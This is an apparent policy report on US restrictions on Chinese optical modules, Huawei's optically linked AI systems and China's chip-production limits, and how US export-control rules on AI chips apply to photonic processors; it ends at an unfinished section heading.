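I-Connect007 uses the 56% figure for output. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) calls it market share in the headline but manufacturing capacity in the line below. Counterpoint Research's two-thirds estimate is for supply by Chinese vendors. In 金融界's *中信证券点评FCC拟禁中国光模块事件* (2026), the broker CITIC Securities applies that estimate specifically to data-centre modules. If the 56% covers only production inside China, a module that InnoLight assembles in Thailand would count toward the two-thirds but not the 56%. That would explain much of the gap, though the two estimates may also cover different types of module.

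LightCounting made a similar choice in its ranking, which places seven Chinese companies in the top ten. It counts Source Photonics as Chinese, although the company is run from the United States and only its owners are Chinese.

The market is fairly competitive when measured by company. If InnoLight has 27%, Eoptolink has 20% (an assumption) and nobody else has more than 10%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is at most about 1,640, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. If the index is calculated by country instead, China's two-thirds share alone contributes about 4,500 points. A cloud company can make Chinese suppliers compete on price, but that gives it little protection if the American or Chinese government stops the trade.

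### From named companies to components

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American telecoms and approves most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them. It cannot approve devices on its Covered List, which names equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The FCC can add entries only after one of these agencies makes a formal finding. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that devices approved before a listing usually stay legal, but new models need fresh approval.

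For years the list named particular companies, such as Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. In October 2025, the FCC (2025) also barred new devices containing a listed company's modular transmitters, the ready-made radio units that manufacturers build into other products. In December 2025 it began listing whole categories of foreign-made goods, first drones and later routers, power inverters and advanced robots.

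On 22 July 2026 the FCC extended the component rule to "logic-bearing hardware" in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). The term covers almost any part that processes digital signals, so it can include optical modules, according to BTW Media. The FCC must now refuse another manufacturer's device that contains a Huawei chip if it would refuse the same device made by Huawei.

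This rule applies only to parts from companies on the Covered List, which includes neither InnoLight nor Eoptolink. The Pentagon had added InnoLight to a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies in June, a designation the company disputes. That listing restricts government purchasing but does not stop Microsoft or Amazon from buying InnoLight's modules. The FCC also considered barring parts from any company under a foreign adversary's control, which would have affected both module makers. It declined for the time being, citing practical difficulties and a lack of evidence.

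### The draft ban and the September "escape"

On 4 August, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese module types. Officials hoped to publish the ban and put it into force before the end of the year. Models already approved would have stayed on sale.

InnoLight's shares opened almost 14% lower the next day but closed down 7.3%, and Eoptolink's closed down 5.3%. Both suppliers tried to calm investors (Li, 2026, *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*). InnoLight pointed out that the FCC had issued no such document, and Eoptolink said it could not verify the report, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026).

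China's commerce ministry retaliated the same day against an American testing company, Compliance Testing, for supporting the FCC's measures against Chinese firms. The FCC had already taken several such measures, so the ministry was responding to more than the module draft.

American companies objected too. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote to the FCC on 13 August. It asked the agency to target products and companies with clear links to foreign adversaries instead of a whole class of technology, according to 金融界's *FCC扰动再迎积极信号！光模块“一刀切”纳入限制清单概率进一步降低* (2026). The FCC retreated in a similar case later that month, when it narrowed its July restrictions on power inverters, as Casper (2026) reports in *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*.

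As the July component rule was being published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, Chinese investors noticed that the final text did not name InnoLight or Eoptolink. Both companies' shares rose on 11 September, according to 东方财富网's *“FCC光模块禁令”虚惊一场！概念股逆势走强* (2026). In mid-September, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee, 2026) reported that the modules had escaped, but the news concerned only the July rule, which had never applied to their makers. The FCC had not yet decided on the August draft, which did threaten the modules.

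The component rule took effect on 13 October. About a week later, the FCC blocked two products containing chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, according to *Covered List Roundup*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Neither action affected InnoLight or Eoptolink.

The separate ban was still in preparation on 11 November, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that officials were considering banning only modules that run at 3.2T or faster. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects production of these modules to pick up in 2028 and widespread installation in 2029. No final ban had been reported by early December, so American companies could still import Chinese modules. A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in September would keep Chinese modules out of sensitive federal systems but would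 not cover private data centres.

*Small Agency, Big Reach* (Zhou, 2026) reports a Chinese commentator's explanation for the slow progress. According to the commentator, the White House uses the FCC because the agency's rules attract less attention than the Commerce Department's, but the White House also wants to avoid losing supplies that America still needs, including optical modules.

### The security case

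All data sent between servers by fibre passes through an optical module at each end, and each module runs its own firmware, the built-in software that controls it. In its July order, the FCC argues that a manufacturer could hide malicious functions in such hardware and activate them years later. Antivirus software and firewalls generally cannot detect such functions. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the FCC that an adversary could exploit optical modules, among other parts, and that the risks were especially serious in data centres.

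Opponents reply that a module only converts signals and stores no customer data. CITIC Securities and an industry source quoted by Caijing make this argument, and both are close to the Chinese industry. But Fusion Worldwide also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a Chinese module supplier accessing data.

The argument about storage weakens the case for theft more than the case for sabotage. To steal data, a module would have to pick out something useful from more than a trillion bits per second and get it out of the building unnoticed. Encrypting the data before it reaches the module would make this harder. Sabotage only requires a module to stop working, which encryption can't prevent. Thousands of modules failing together could halt a large training run.

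A ban on new models would reduce this risk slowly, because the modules already in use would stay in place. A 3.2T limit would also let American companies keep installing Chinese 1.6T modules for years. Supporters can answer that the ban would at least keep the newest data centers from becoming equally dependent.

### What a ban would cost American companies

Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research expects cloud companies to pay more for modules and get less use out of their processors, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. The idle processors would probably cost them far more than the higher module prices. Suppose modules make up 5% of the cost of an AI cluster. If their price rises by half, the cluster costs 2.5% more. If a shortage leaves a fifth of the processors unconnected, the owner cannot use a fifth of the computing power it paid for.

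John Miller of ITI warned that a ban could nearly halt data-centre construction. Microsoft, which lobbied against the ban, has 35 American data centres under construction and another 134 planned. The warning would be plausible for a sudden ban on all Chinese modules, but is hard to apply to the measure under discussion, because companies could still buy the approved 800G and 1.6T models and a 3.2T limit would have little effect before 2028.

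### Who could fill the gap

Coherent and Lumentum make competing modules but lack the scale to replace the Chinese suppliers, according to a report by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Other possible replacements include Broadcom, Applied Optoelectronics and Fabrinet, which assembles optical products for other companies, mainly in Thailand. JPMorgan estimates that a ban could be worth about $10 billion to American suppliers.

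Non-Chinese companies supply about a third of the world's modules. Assuming American buyers account for 60% of demand, a complete ban on Chinese modules would require those companies to produce roughly 1.8 times as much, even if they sold to no one else. If demand doubled in the meantime, they would need to produce roughly 3.6 times their present output. A ban limited to 3.2T modules would require a smaller increase.

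Counterpoint Research thinks Western suppliers would need 12 to 24 months to take over the Chinese volume, according to Fusion Worldwide. A 3.2T limit would give them about that long. But new assembly lines also need lasers, which will probably be scarce until around 2029. Profit may be another obstacle. 半导体产业纵横 reports that many in the industry think foreign optical companies avoid products with gross margins below 50%.

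Whether American companies need replacements depends on how the FCC defines "Chinese". *光被禁，雷声大雨点小？* (段 and 张, 2026) describes three possibilities. If the definition is based on the place of final assembly, InnoLight can supply American customers from Thailand. If it is based on the origin of the main chips, InnoLight's Thai modules are legal only without Chinese lasers or processors. If it is based on the company's nationality, the ban covers every InnoLight factory. The first definition is the mildest, and would move jobs out of China but leave American companies with the same suppliers. It would also do little for security, since the same company would still write the firmware.

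### Whether co-packaged optics would help

Nvidia's co-packaged switches would reduce the role of Chinese assemblers, since TSMC does most of the work on their optics. 段 and 张 point out that the optical converter is also no longer a separate product, so an import ban can't easily single it out. But a cloud company that adopted these switches to be safer from a trade dispute with Beijing would rely more on TSMC, which would leave it more exposed to a disruption in Taiwan.

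Chinese companies would still be in the supply chain. Nvidia lists TFC, a Chinese maker of optical parts, among the partners for its co-packaged switches. TFC also owns 35% of a new joint venture in Singapore that will sell optical products outside China. InnoLight and Eoptolink plan to sell the optical converters separately, as well as complete modules.

Near-packaged optics, which stay outside the chip's package, would preserve much more of the Chinese module makers' business than co-packaged optics would. Google ordered 12 million near-packaged modules in April 2026 for its next AI clusters, according to 半导体产业纵横. InnoLight won 60% of the order and Eoptolink the other 40%. I-Connect007 warns that the FCC could extend its restrictions to both near-packaged and co-packaged optics. If those restrictions were based on company nationality, Google would have to replace both of its suppliers,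 while Nvidia would still have TSMC.

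## Whether photonics lets China get round chipmaking controls

Photonics could help China make up for its lack of advanced chips. Optical links can join many weaker electronic chips into one powerful system, and photonic processors could do some of the work of advanced chips. China already uses optical links on a large scale, and its companies make most of the world's optical modules, so it can supply much of what the links require. In September 2025 Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said the company would meet demand by building very large systems with chips made on the process nodes "practically available to the Chinese mainland", according to Huawei.

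### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's best-known system, the CloudMatrix 384, joins 384 of its Ascend 910C processors. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compare it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Each Ascend is about a third as fast as a Blackwell GPU, but Huawei uses more than five times as many, so its system reaches 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with about 180 for the NVL72. The CloudMatrix also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

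Nvidia can connect its 72 GPUs with copper because they share a rack. At the high data rates these systems use, electrical links become unreliable beyond about a metre, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026). Huawei's system fills 16 racks, so it needs 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per processor.

Huawei's engineers describe the network in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Each server holds eight Ascend processors and seven switch chips, and each switch chip connects to 16 others in four racks that contain only switches. All the processors can send data at full speed at once. Bandwidth drops by less than 3% when data leaves the server, and the delay grows by less than a microsecond. In Nvidia's current system, each GPU's bandwidth drops to a ninth when data leaves the rack, according to Epoch AI.

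The modules are a simpler type with no signal-processing chip, so Huawei avoids the Marvell and Broadcom chips that other Chinese module makers buy. But the network needs 448 electronic switch chips, more than the number of AI processors. Of these, 336 are in the 48 servers and 112 are in the switch racks. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, believe that TSMC makes these switch chips for shell companies acting for Huawei.

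The CloudMatrix uses 4.1 times as much power as the NVL72, and about 2.5 times as much per operation. Patel and colleagues think China can accept this because it has plenty of electricity and few chips. In 2022, Nvidia also announced an optically linked system of 256 GPUs, but it never put the system into production because all the optical modules made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

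### How well the chips work together

Peak speed overstates what a large system achieves, because processors spend part of their time waiting for data:

useful speed = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the software achieves. Better links raise utilisation and let engineers add chips without lowering it too much, but they don't change each chip's peak speed.

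Huawei's strongest evidence comes from running DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain 256 "experts", or sub-networks, and each token goes to only eight of them. Huawei spread the experts over 320 processor dies so that each die held one. The dies then had to exchange many small messages, which a fast network handles well. Each Ascend generated 1,943 tokens per second, compared with the average of 1,850 that DeepSeek has reported for each Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 made for China.

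This comparison somewhat favours Huawei, because Huawei ran a controlled test while DeepSeek reported an average over real traffic. The H800 is also two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. Still, the result shows that optically linked Chinese-designed chips can run a large, widely used model at a competitive speed.

The evidence on training is weaker. 陶 describes the CloudMatrix as able to train leading models but doesn't name one. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help but still could not complete a training run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI uses this example to illustrate how immature Huawei's software is, a problem that optical links can't fix.

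### The systems of 2026

Huawei is now building much larger systems. The table gives peak speeds, at 16-bit precision for the first two systems and 8-bit for the others.

| System | Chips | Petaflops | Petaflops per chip | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 | 0.8 | In use |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 180 | 2.5 | In use |
| Huawei Atlas 950, as first shown | 1,024 | 1,000 | 1 | Exhibited in July 2026 |
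| Huawei Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | 8,000 | 1 | Planned for late 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 supernode | 4,096 | 8,000 | 2 | Due in the second half of 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1,260 | 17.5 | Due in the second half of 2026 |

The full-size Atlas 950 would fill 160 cabinets and cover 1,000 square metres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*. It would be more than six times as fast as a Rubin rack but would need 114 times as many chips. Nvidia's per-chip lead has grown from about threefold to more than 17-fold in one generation, so Huawei must connect more and more chips to keep up.

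A network this large also can't connect all its chips equally well. The Atlas 950 has 64 chips in each cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group and eight groups, and data for a distant chip has to share links with other traffic. Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network, but much less may reach a distant chip when the network is busy. Epoch AI points out that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much gets through.

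Optical modules also fail. If a module lasts a million hours on average, a CloudMatrix loses one about every six days, and a system with 48,000 modules loses one every 21 hours. For the Ascend 960 supernode, Huawei plans to replace pluggable modules with 5,500 near-packaged optical units. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that these units replace 40,000 modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, puts the number of modules replaced at 48,000, which fits better with the stated capacity of each unit, and adds that the system should run twice as long between faults.

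### More than five times as many chips

In December 2025, the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Bloomberg reported that the CloudMatrix had impressed White House officials, who thought it performed as well as the NVL72. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, objected in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He accepts that the CloudMatrix beats the NVL72 but notes that it takes more than five times as many chips. Moolenaar argues that a country's total computing power matters most in advanced AI. A country short of chips can build a few impressive systems and still have far less computing power overall.

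The production figures support this argument. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output will equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% given the uncertainty. In September 2026, Huawei postponed selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not even meet Chinese demand, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

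TechNode reports that Huawei had installed more than 1,000 systems of Ascend 910C chips by then. (董 applies the figure to the newer Ascend 950 systems, but 1,000 of those, with 1,024 chips each, would take roughly all the 950s Huawei is expected to make in 2026.) If each 910C system has 384 chips, 1,000 systems have the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Nvidia produces that much computing power in five days at its 2026 rate.

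Moolenaar also cites the research firm TechInsights, which found that the 910C's main components came from TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. A thousand CloudMatrix systems need only 768,000 dies, at two per 910C. All the systems installed so far could therefore contain Taiwanese dies, so they are better evidence of what China can do with smuggled chips than without them. But the letter was more doubtful about Chinese production than later events justify. Huawei has since moved on to the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC.

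CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national chip totals are not decisive, because China needs only to gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up with its American rivals. It says China could already match a training cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Optical links are useful for connecting chips in a cluster like this. But CSIS also expects a single leading model to need millions of GPUs by 2030, when a shortage of chips would hold back even a laboratory that got most of the national supply. Concentrating chips also does little for companies that need them to serve large numbers of users.

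### What this asks of Chinese factories

A country that links weaker chips has to produce more silicon for the same performance. About 80 of the 910C's dies, each roughly 665 square millimetres, fit on a 12-inch wafer. If half of them work, a CloudMatrix takes 19 wafers. An NVL72 has 144 dies of up to about 850 square millimetres, and about 60 of these fit on a wafer. If 80% of them work, an NVL72 takes three wafers. The CloudMatrix is faster, but at these yields Huawei still needs almost four times as many wafers as Nvidia for the same peak performance.

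The yields are assumptions. The 钛媒体 column *华为43%，寒武11%* puts SMIC's yield at just over 50% in 2025, but its figures are not always consistent. Large dies also usually have lower yields than small ones, which is probably why Huawei gave the Ascend 950 two dies of about 400 square millimetres each.

By the same method, Huawei would have to make 46 million Ascend 950s to match Nvidia's entire 2026 output, since each is about half as fast as an H100. About 143 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer.

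| Share of dies that work | Ascend 950s per wafer | Wafers needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 77,000 |
| 50% | 36 | 107,000 |
| 30% | 21 | 179,000 |

Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and finer would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Matching Nvidia would therefore take 1.3 to 3 times SMIC's whole advanced capacity in 2026, leaving nothing for phones or other companies' AI chips. SMIC is aiming for 100,000 wafers a month, and Huawei is adding two factories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

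Epoch AI expects roughly one million Ascend 950s to be made in 2026, which would take only about 2,500 wafers a month at a 50% yield. SMIC could make many more dies than that. Both Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues conclude that high-bandwidth memory is what limits Huawei. A CloudMatrix has 384 910Cs with eight stacks of this memory each, so it needs 3,072 stacks, compared with 576 for an NVL72. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for about 650 CloudMatrix systems.

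They also predicted that without more foreign memory Huawei would make fewer than a million AI chips in 2026. Huawei will probably beat that forecast, partly with stockpiled and smuggled memory but mostly by using slower memory in half of its chips. Those chips are best suited to reading prompts. Optical links did not ease the memory shortage, and using more chips makes it worse.

Huawei has priority at SMIC, while China's smaller chip designers struggle to get wafers at all. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips.

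### CHIPX and the Shanghai laboratory

Photonic processors would help China in a different way, by reducing the number of advanced chips it needs. China has some of what it needs to make these processors, including the leading commercial supplier of thin-film lithium niobate wafers. In June 2025 CHIPX announced that it had completed its lithium niobate line in Wuxi, but MERICS still classes this as a research line.

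Even at its full capacity of 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, the line could not replace many GPUs. If CHIPX used it only for processors as large and fast as Lightmatter's, which have four photonic cores of about 350 square millimetres each, a wafer would fit around 33 cores, enough for eight processors. If every core worked, the line would produce 96,000 processors a year, enough to do the 16-bit work of about 6,400 H100s. Huawei's Ascend output in 2026 is almost 140 times that. The line may be more useful for making modulators, because an optical link needs only small photonic chips.

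Zou Weiwen's photonic computing laboratory in Shanghai, which opened in June 2026, is at an even earlier stage. It may help solve the scientific and software problems Zou describes, but it does not yet add to China's supply of processors.

### Thousandfold speed-ups

Some Chinese claims suggest that a few photonic chips could replace many GPUs. Whether this is true depends on the task and on what the photonic chips were compared with.

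In 2023 researchers at Tsinghua University presented ACCEL, an all-analog vision chip that works without converters. CSIS reports that SMIC made it with a decades-old 180 nm process, and that its developers claimed it was 3,000 times as fast as a top GPU and 4 million times as energy-efficient. This does little to show that China can do without advanced factories, because the claim applies to certain vision tasks, where the input is already light. A language model takes text as input and has billions of weights, so it gains nothing from ACCEL's design. A small image task also leaves most of a GPU idle, which makes the GPU look slower than it is.

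The economist Chen Wenling made the thousandfold claim without naming a task or a rival chip. Chen was apparently referring to a production line planned by the Beijing company Sintone, so the figure was a hope for future products rather than a measurement. Lightelligence's PACE processor did beat a GPU by a wide margin, but on an optimisation problem, not an AI model.

Optical links can cut transmission delay sharply and still shorten a computing job only slightly. In March 2026 Lightelligence and three partners, including the GPU designer Biren, announced a system that cuts transmission delay by more than 90% compared with electrical switching, according to Caixin's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). If data spends 10% of a job's running time in transit, cutting that delay by 90% shortens the job by 9%.

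### Lightelligence's business

Lightelligence's accounts show how much of this technology customers buy. Its founder, Yichen Shen, had argued that light could make 28 nm electronics as good as 7 nm. The company listed in Hong Kong on 28 April 2026. KrASIA's *Lightelligence nears Hong Kong IPO with optical AI infrastructure push* reports from the prospectus that revenue rose from RMB 60 million in 2024 to RMB 106 million ($15.5 million) in 2025. The company lost RMB 1.34 billion in 2025, almost 13 times its revenue.

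Optical links brought in 79.2% of Lightelligence's revenue, according to Caixin, which leaves at most RMB 22 million (about $3 million) for optical computing. A single customer accounted for 40.6% of all sales. The company advertises itself as the world leader in cumulative shipments of optical computing chips. That may well be true, but the leader's low revenue from them shows how small the market is.

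Lightelligence's position in optical links is also modest. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan gives it 88.3% of sales by independent Chinese suppliers of links that join processors into one system. But it has only 1.4% of the whole Chinese market, while Huawei has 98.4%. The market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 9,700, close to a monopoly. Thus optical links have so far strengthened one large Chinese company instead of spreading the business among many.

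Lightelligence says its links raise customers' utilisation by more than 50% on average. If so, a customer could do the same work with a third fewer GPUs, which would be a real help to a country short of chips. But the figure is the company's own, and the company doesn't say how poor the customers' earlier networks were. The links are also useful only with GPUs to connect. Partners such as Biren depend on the same limited SMIC capacity as everyone else, so a wafer shortage limits Lightelligence's sales too.

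Lightelligence has itself used a foreign foundry, TSMC, to make Hummingbird. SMIC, like TSMC, has a 28 nm process, so Lightelligence could move production of chips like Hummingbird to China after redesigning them. Neither KrASIA nor Caixin names the foundries Lightelligence uses now.

Investors expect Lightelligence to grow far beyond its present business. Its share price rose 383% on the first day of trading, which valued the company at HK$81.5 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue (Li, 2026, *Lightelligence jumps 383% on Hong Kong debut*). Frost & Sullivan estimates that optical computing had less than 0.5% of China's market for chips that run AI models in 2025 and projects that its share will reach 20% by 2040. To reach that share, optical computing sales would have to grow at least 28% a year faster than the market for 15 years.

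### How far each route has got

Optical links have already made China less dependent on Nvidia. Chinese companies can rent or buy a domestic system that runs a large model well, and few of them could have run one well on separate Ascend chips. The links have not made China less dependent on advanced chip factories or high-bandwidth memory, and China needs more of both because of them.

Huawei's output in 2027 will be a good test, because Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. Epoch AI projects that, with only Chinese memory, Huawei's output will stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it held at 4% without smuggled parts, that would show that China was overcoming its main bottleneck, though mostly because of CXMT and SMIC. A leading model trained entirely on Ascend 950s, with published utilisation figures across thousands of chips, would be better evidence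 for the links themselves.

Photonic processors have not measurably reduced China's need for advanced chips. To supply a tenth of the computing power that Huawei will add in 2026, China would need about 1.3 million processors like Lightmatter's, or 14 production lines the size of CHIPX's running without a single defect. Because Chinese buyers often can't get Nvidia's Rubin, a photonic processor would be useful there if it beat Huawei's Ascend 950, which performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Lightelligence's newest processor, PACE 2, has a 128 × 128 matrix. If it runs at the same speed as the original PACE, it performs about 11 trillion operations per second, which makes the Ascend roughly 90 times as fast.

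## Whether export controls and compute thresholds cover photonic chips

American export rules restrict AI chips mainly by how much arithmetic they can do. The current wording refers to digital processors, so it might not cover photonic ones. This hardly matters for now, because no programmable photonic processor with a published speed is clearly fast enough to need a licence, even if all its optical arithmetic is counted.

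### How the United States classifies AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list of goods that need an export licence. AI chips come under entry 3A090. In the version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Control List* that applied on 12 August 2026, the entry covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" that reach certain levels of performance. (Washington issued further chip rules in November, so some details may have changed.)

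The main measure is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is its theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-adds per second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each multiply-add as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip supports several number formats, the exporter has to use the one that gives the highest TPP. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

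The other measure shows how tightly the designer has packed that performance:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area is in square millimetres and includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors. These transistors, such as the fin-shaped ones that most foundries introduced at 16 or 14 nm, stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat in it. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the density test in 2023 to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

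| Entry | TPP | Performance density | Where exports need a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Worldwide, on paper |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Worldwide, on paper |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | China and other listed countries |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | China and other listed countries |

A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside the table at any density.

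### Lightmatter's processor as an example

Lightmatter's 2025 processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the company counted multiplications and additions separately, that is 32.75 trillion multiply-adds, and

TPP = 2 × 32.75 × 16 = 1,048

This is about two-thirds of the lowest threshold. But the size of the optical cores suggests that Lightmatter may have counted each multiply-add as one operation. The TPP would then be 2 × 65.5 × 16 = 2,096, and whether the processor needed a licence would depend on its performance density.

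At a TPP of 2,096, the density reaches 3.2 only if the applicable die area is 655 square millimetres or less. Lightmatter's two control chips count towards this area because they are made on a 12 nm process, which uses non-planar transistors. The photonic cores probably don't count, because they appear to be made on a much older process. The four cores measure about 350 square millimetres each and sit on top of the control chips, so the control chips probably cover about 1,400 square millimetres in total. That makes the density about 1.5, too low for a processor with this TPP to need a licence.

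| Processor | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q.ANT NPU Gen 2 | 0.008 | 16 | 0.1 |
| Lightelligence PACE 2, at the original PACE's speed | 11 | 8 | 90 |
| Lightmatter (2025) | 65.5 to 131 | 16 | 1,048 to 2,096 |
| Q.ANT's target for 2028 | 100 | 16 | 1,600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 8 | 140,000 |

If Q.ANT keeps its 16-bit format and meets its target, its 2028 processor will land exactly on the lowest threshold.

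### Whether optical arithmetic counts

All these figures include optical multiplications in TPP. An exporter could argue that they don't count, because 3A090 applies to chips with "digital processing units" and an optical core is analog. The bureau could reply that Lightmatter's package also contains digital units, and that TPP under the technical note is the total for all processing units on the chip, not just the digital ones. The entry's examples also include in-memory processors, some of which multiply with analog currents.

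The history of the entry helps the exporter. When the Bureau of Industry and Security created 3A090 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it explicitly included "processing units using photonics or non-linear optics". An analog chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips and its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by 8, came to 4,800 or more. A year later the bureau replaced this text with the present formula, giving simpler calculations as a reason. That is not a judgement that photonic processors are harmless, but a lawyer could still point out that the bureau knew how to include photonics and took the explicit mention out.

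The deletion did not free any photonic processor known then or since. Under the 2022 formula, Lightmatter's processor would have scored 65.5 × 8 = 524. Even the highest count the old wording allowed, which treated every weight as an extra input, gives only about 2,100.

Chips that fall outside 3A090 may still come under 3A991.p, which in 2022 covered any chip performing at least 8 trillion operations per second. But that entry requires licences only for exports to a few heavily sanctioned countries, so most buyers in China are unaffected.

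### Bit length and die area

The TPP formula uses a bit length, but the brightness of a beam of light has none, so applying the formula requires an assumption. An exporter could use the length of the digital numbers that enter the processor, the resolution of its converters or the precision that the optics achieve in practice. Using 8 bits instead of 16 for Lightmatter's processor would halve its TPP to between 524 and 1,048, which is below the lowest threshold.

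The Bureau of Industry and Security might decide this as it does in entry 3A002.h, which covers equipment with fast analog-to-digital converters. There it counts the bits in the converter's output and expressly disregards the converter's effective precision. By analogy, an analog multiplier's bit length would be that of its digital inputs, however noisy the optics. The same entry might also apply directly to some photonic processors, because it covers electronic equipment that converts signals at 8 or 9 bits more than 1.3 billion times a second per channel and then processes the data. Lightmatter's processor seems to run at about one billion samples per second, but a design that runs at ten billion would be well over the limit.

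If all of a photonic processor's electronics use planar 28 nm transistors, as those of the original PACE do, its applicable die area is zero. Its performance density is then undefined, because the formula divides by that area, and the entry has no rule for this case. If a chip without a density meets none of the density thresholds, it could reach a TPP of 4,799 without a licence. If the bureau treated the density as infinite, the same chip would need a licence at a TPP of 1,600 or more.

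The difference could influence a designer's choice of process. A photonic processor with a TPP of 2,000 and a 100-square-millimetre control chip made at 12 nm has a density of 20, which puts it in the strictest category. If the designer moved the control circuits to 28 nm, the processor might need no licence at all. Above a TPP of 4,800, density no longer matters. PACE 2 has only about one-eighteenth of the TPP at which the choice of process would start to matter.

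### Processors that are not chips

Entry 3A090 applies to integrated circuits, and 4A090 applies to computers that contain them. Lumai's processor and Microsoft's experimental optical computer send light through open space between separate parts, so their optical processors aren't integrated circuits. If none of the electronic chips in such a machine meets the criteria of 3A090 on its own, the machine could fall outside both entries, however fast it is.

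This gap may matter sooner than the others because Lumai's matrices are large. For one pass through a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix at 8 bits, the number of operations multiplied by the bit length is about 67 million, so 72 million passes per second would give a TPP of 4,800. By comparison, Lightmatter's cores appear to complete about a billion passes per second. Lumai has not published a speed for Iris Nova that would show whether its TPP reaches 4,800.

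An older entry, 4A004, does control "optical computers", and American allies have the same entry on their lists. It covers computers that represent data with light and whose logic elements are directly coupled optical devices. The all-optical processor that Akhetonics plans would fit this description well. Lumai's server is harder to classify, because light does the matrix multiplication but digital electronics do most of the other work. In 2023 the bureau added restrictions on 4A004 items that also reach the AI chip thresholds, but whether an item reaches them again depends on how the exporter calculates TPP.

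The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also has a gap. Entry 3A090.c restricts sales of this memory to China, except where it shares a package with a logic chip whose main function is processing. A slow photonic processor sold with HBM in its package could therefore bring the memory that Huawei lacks into China. This is hypothetical so far, since Lightmatter's processor appears to use ordinary memory.

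### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

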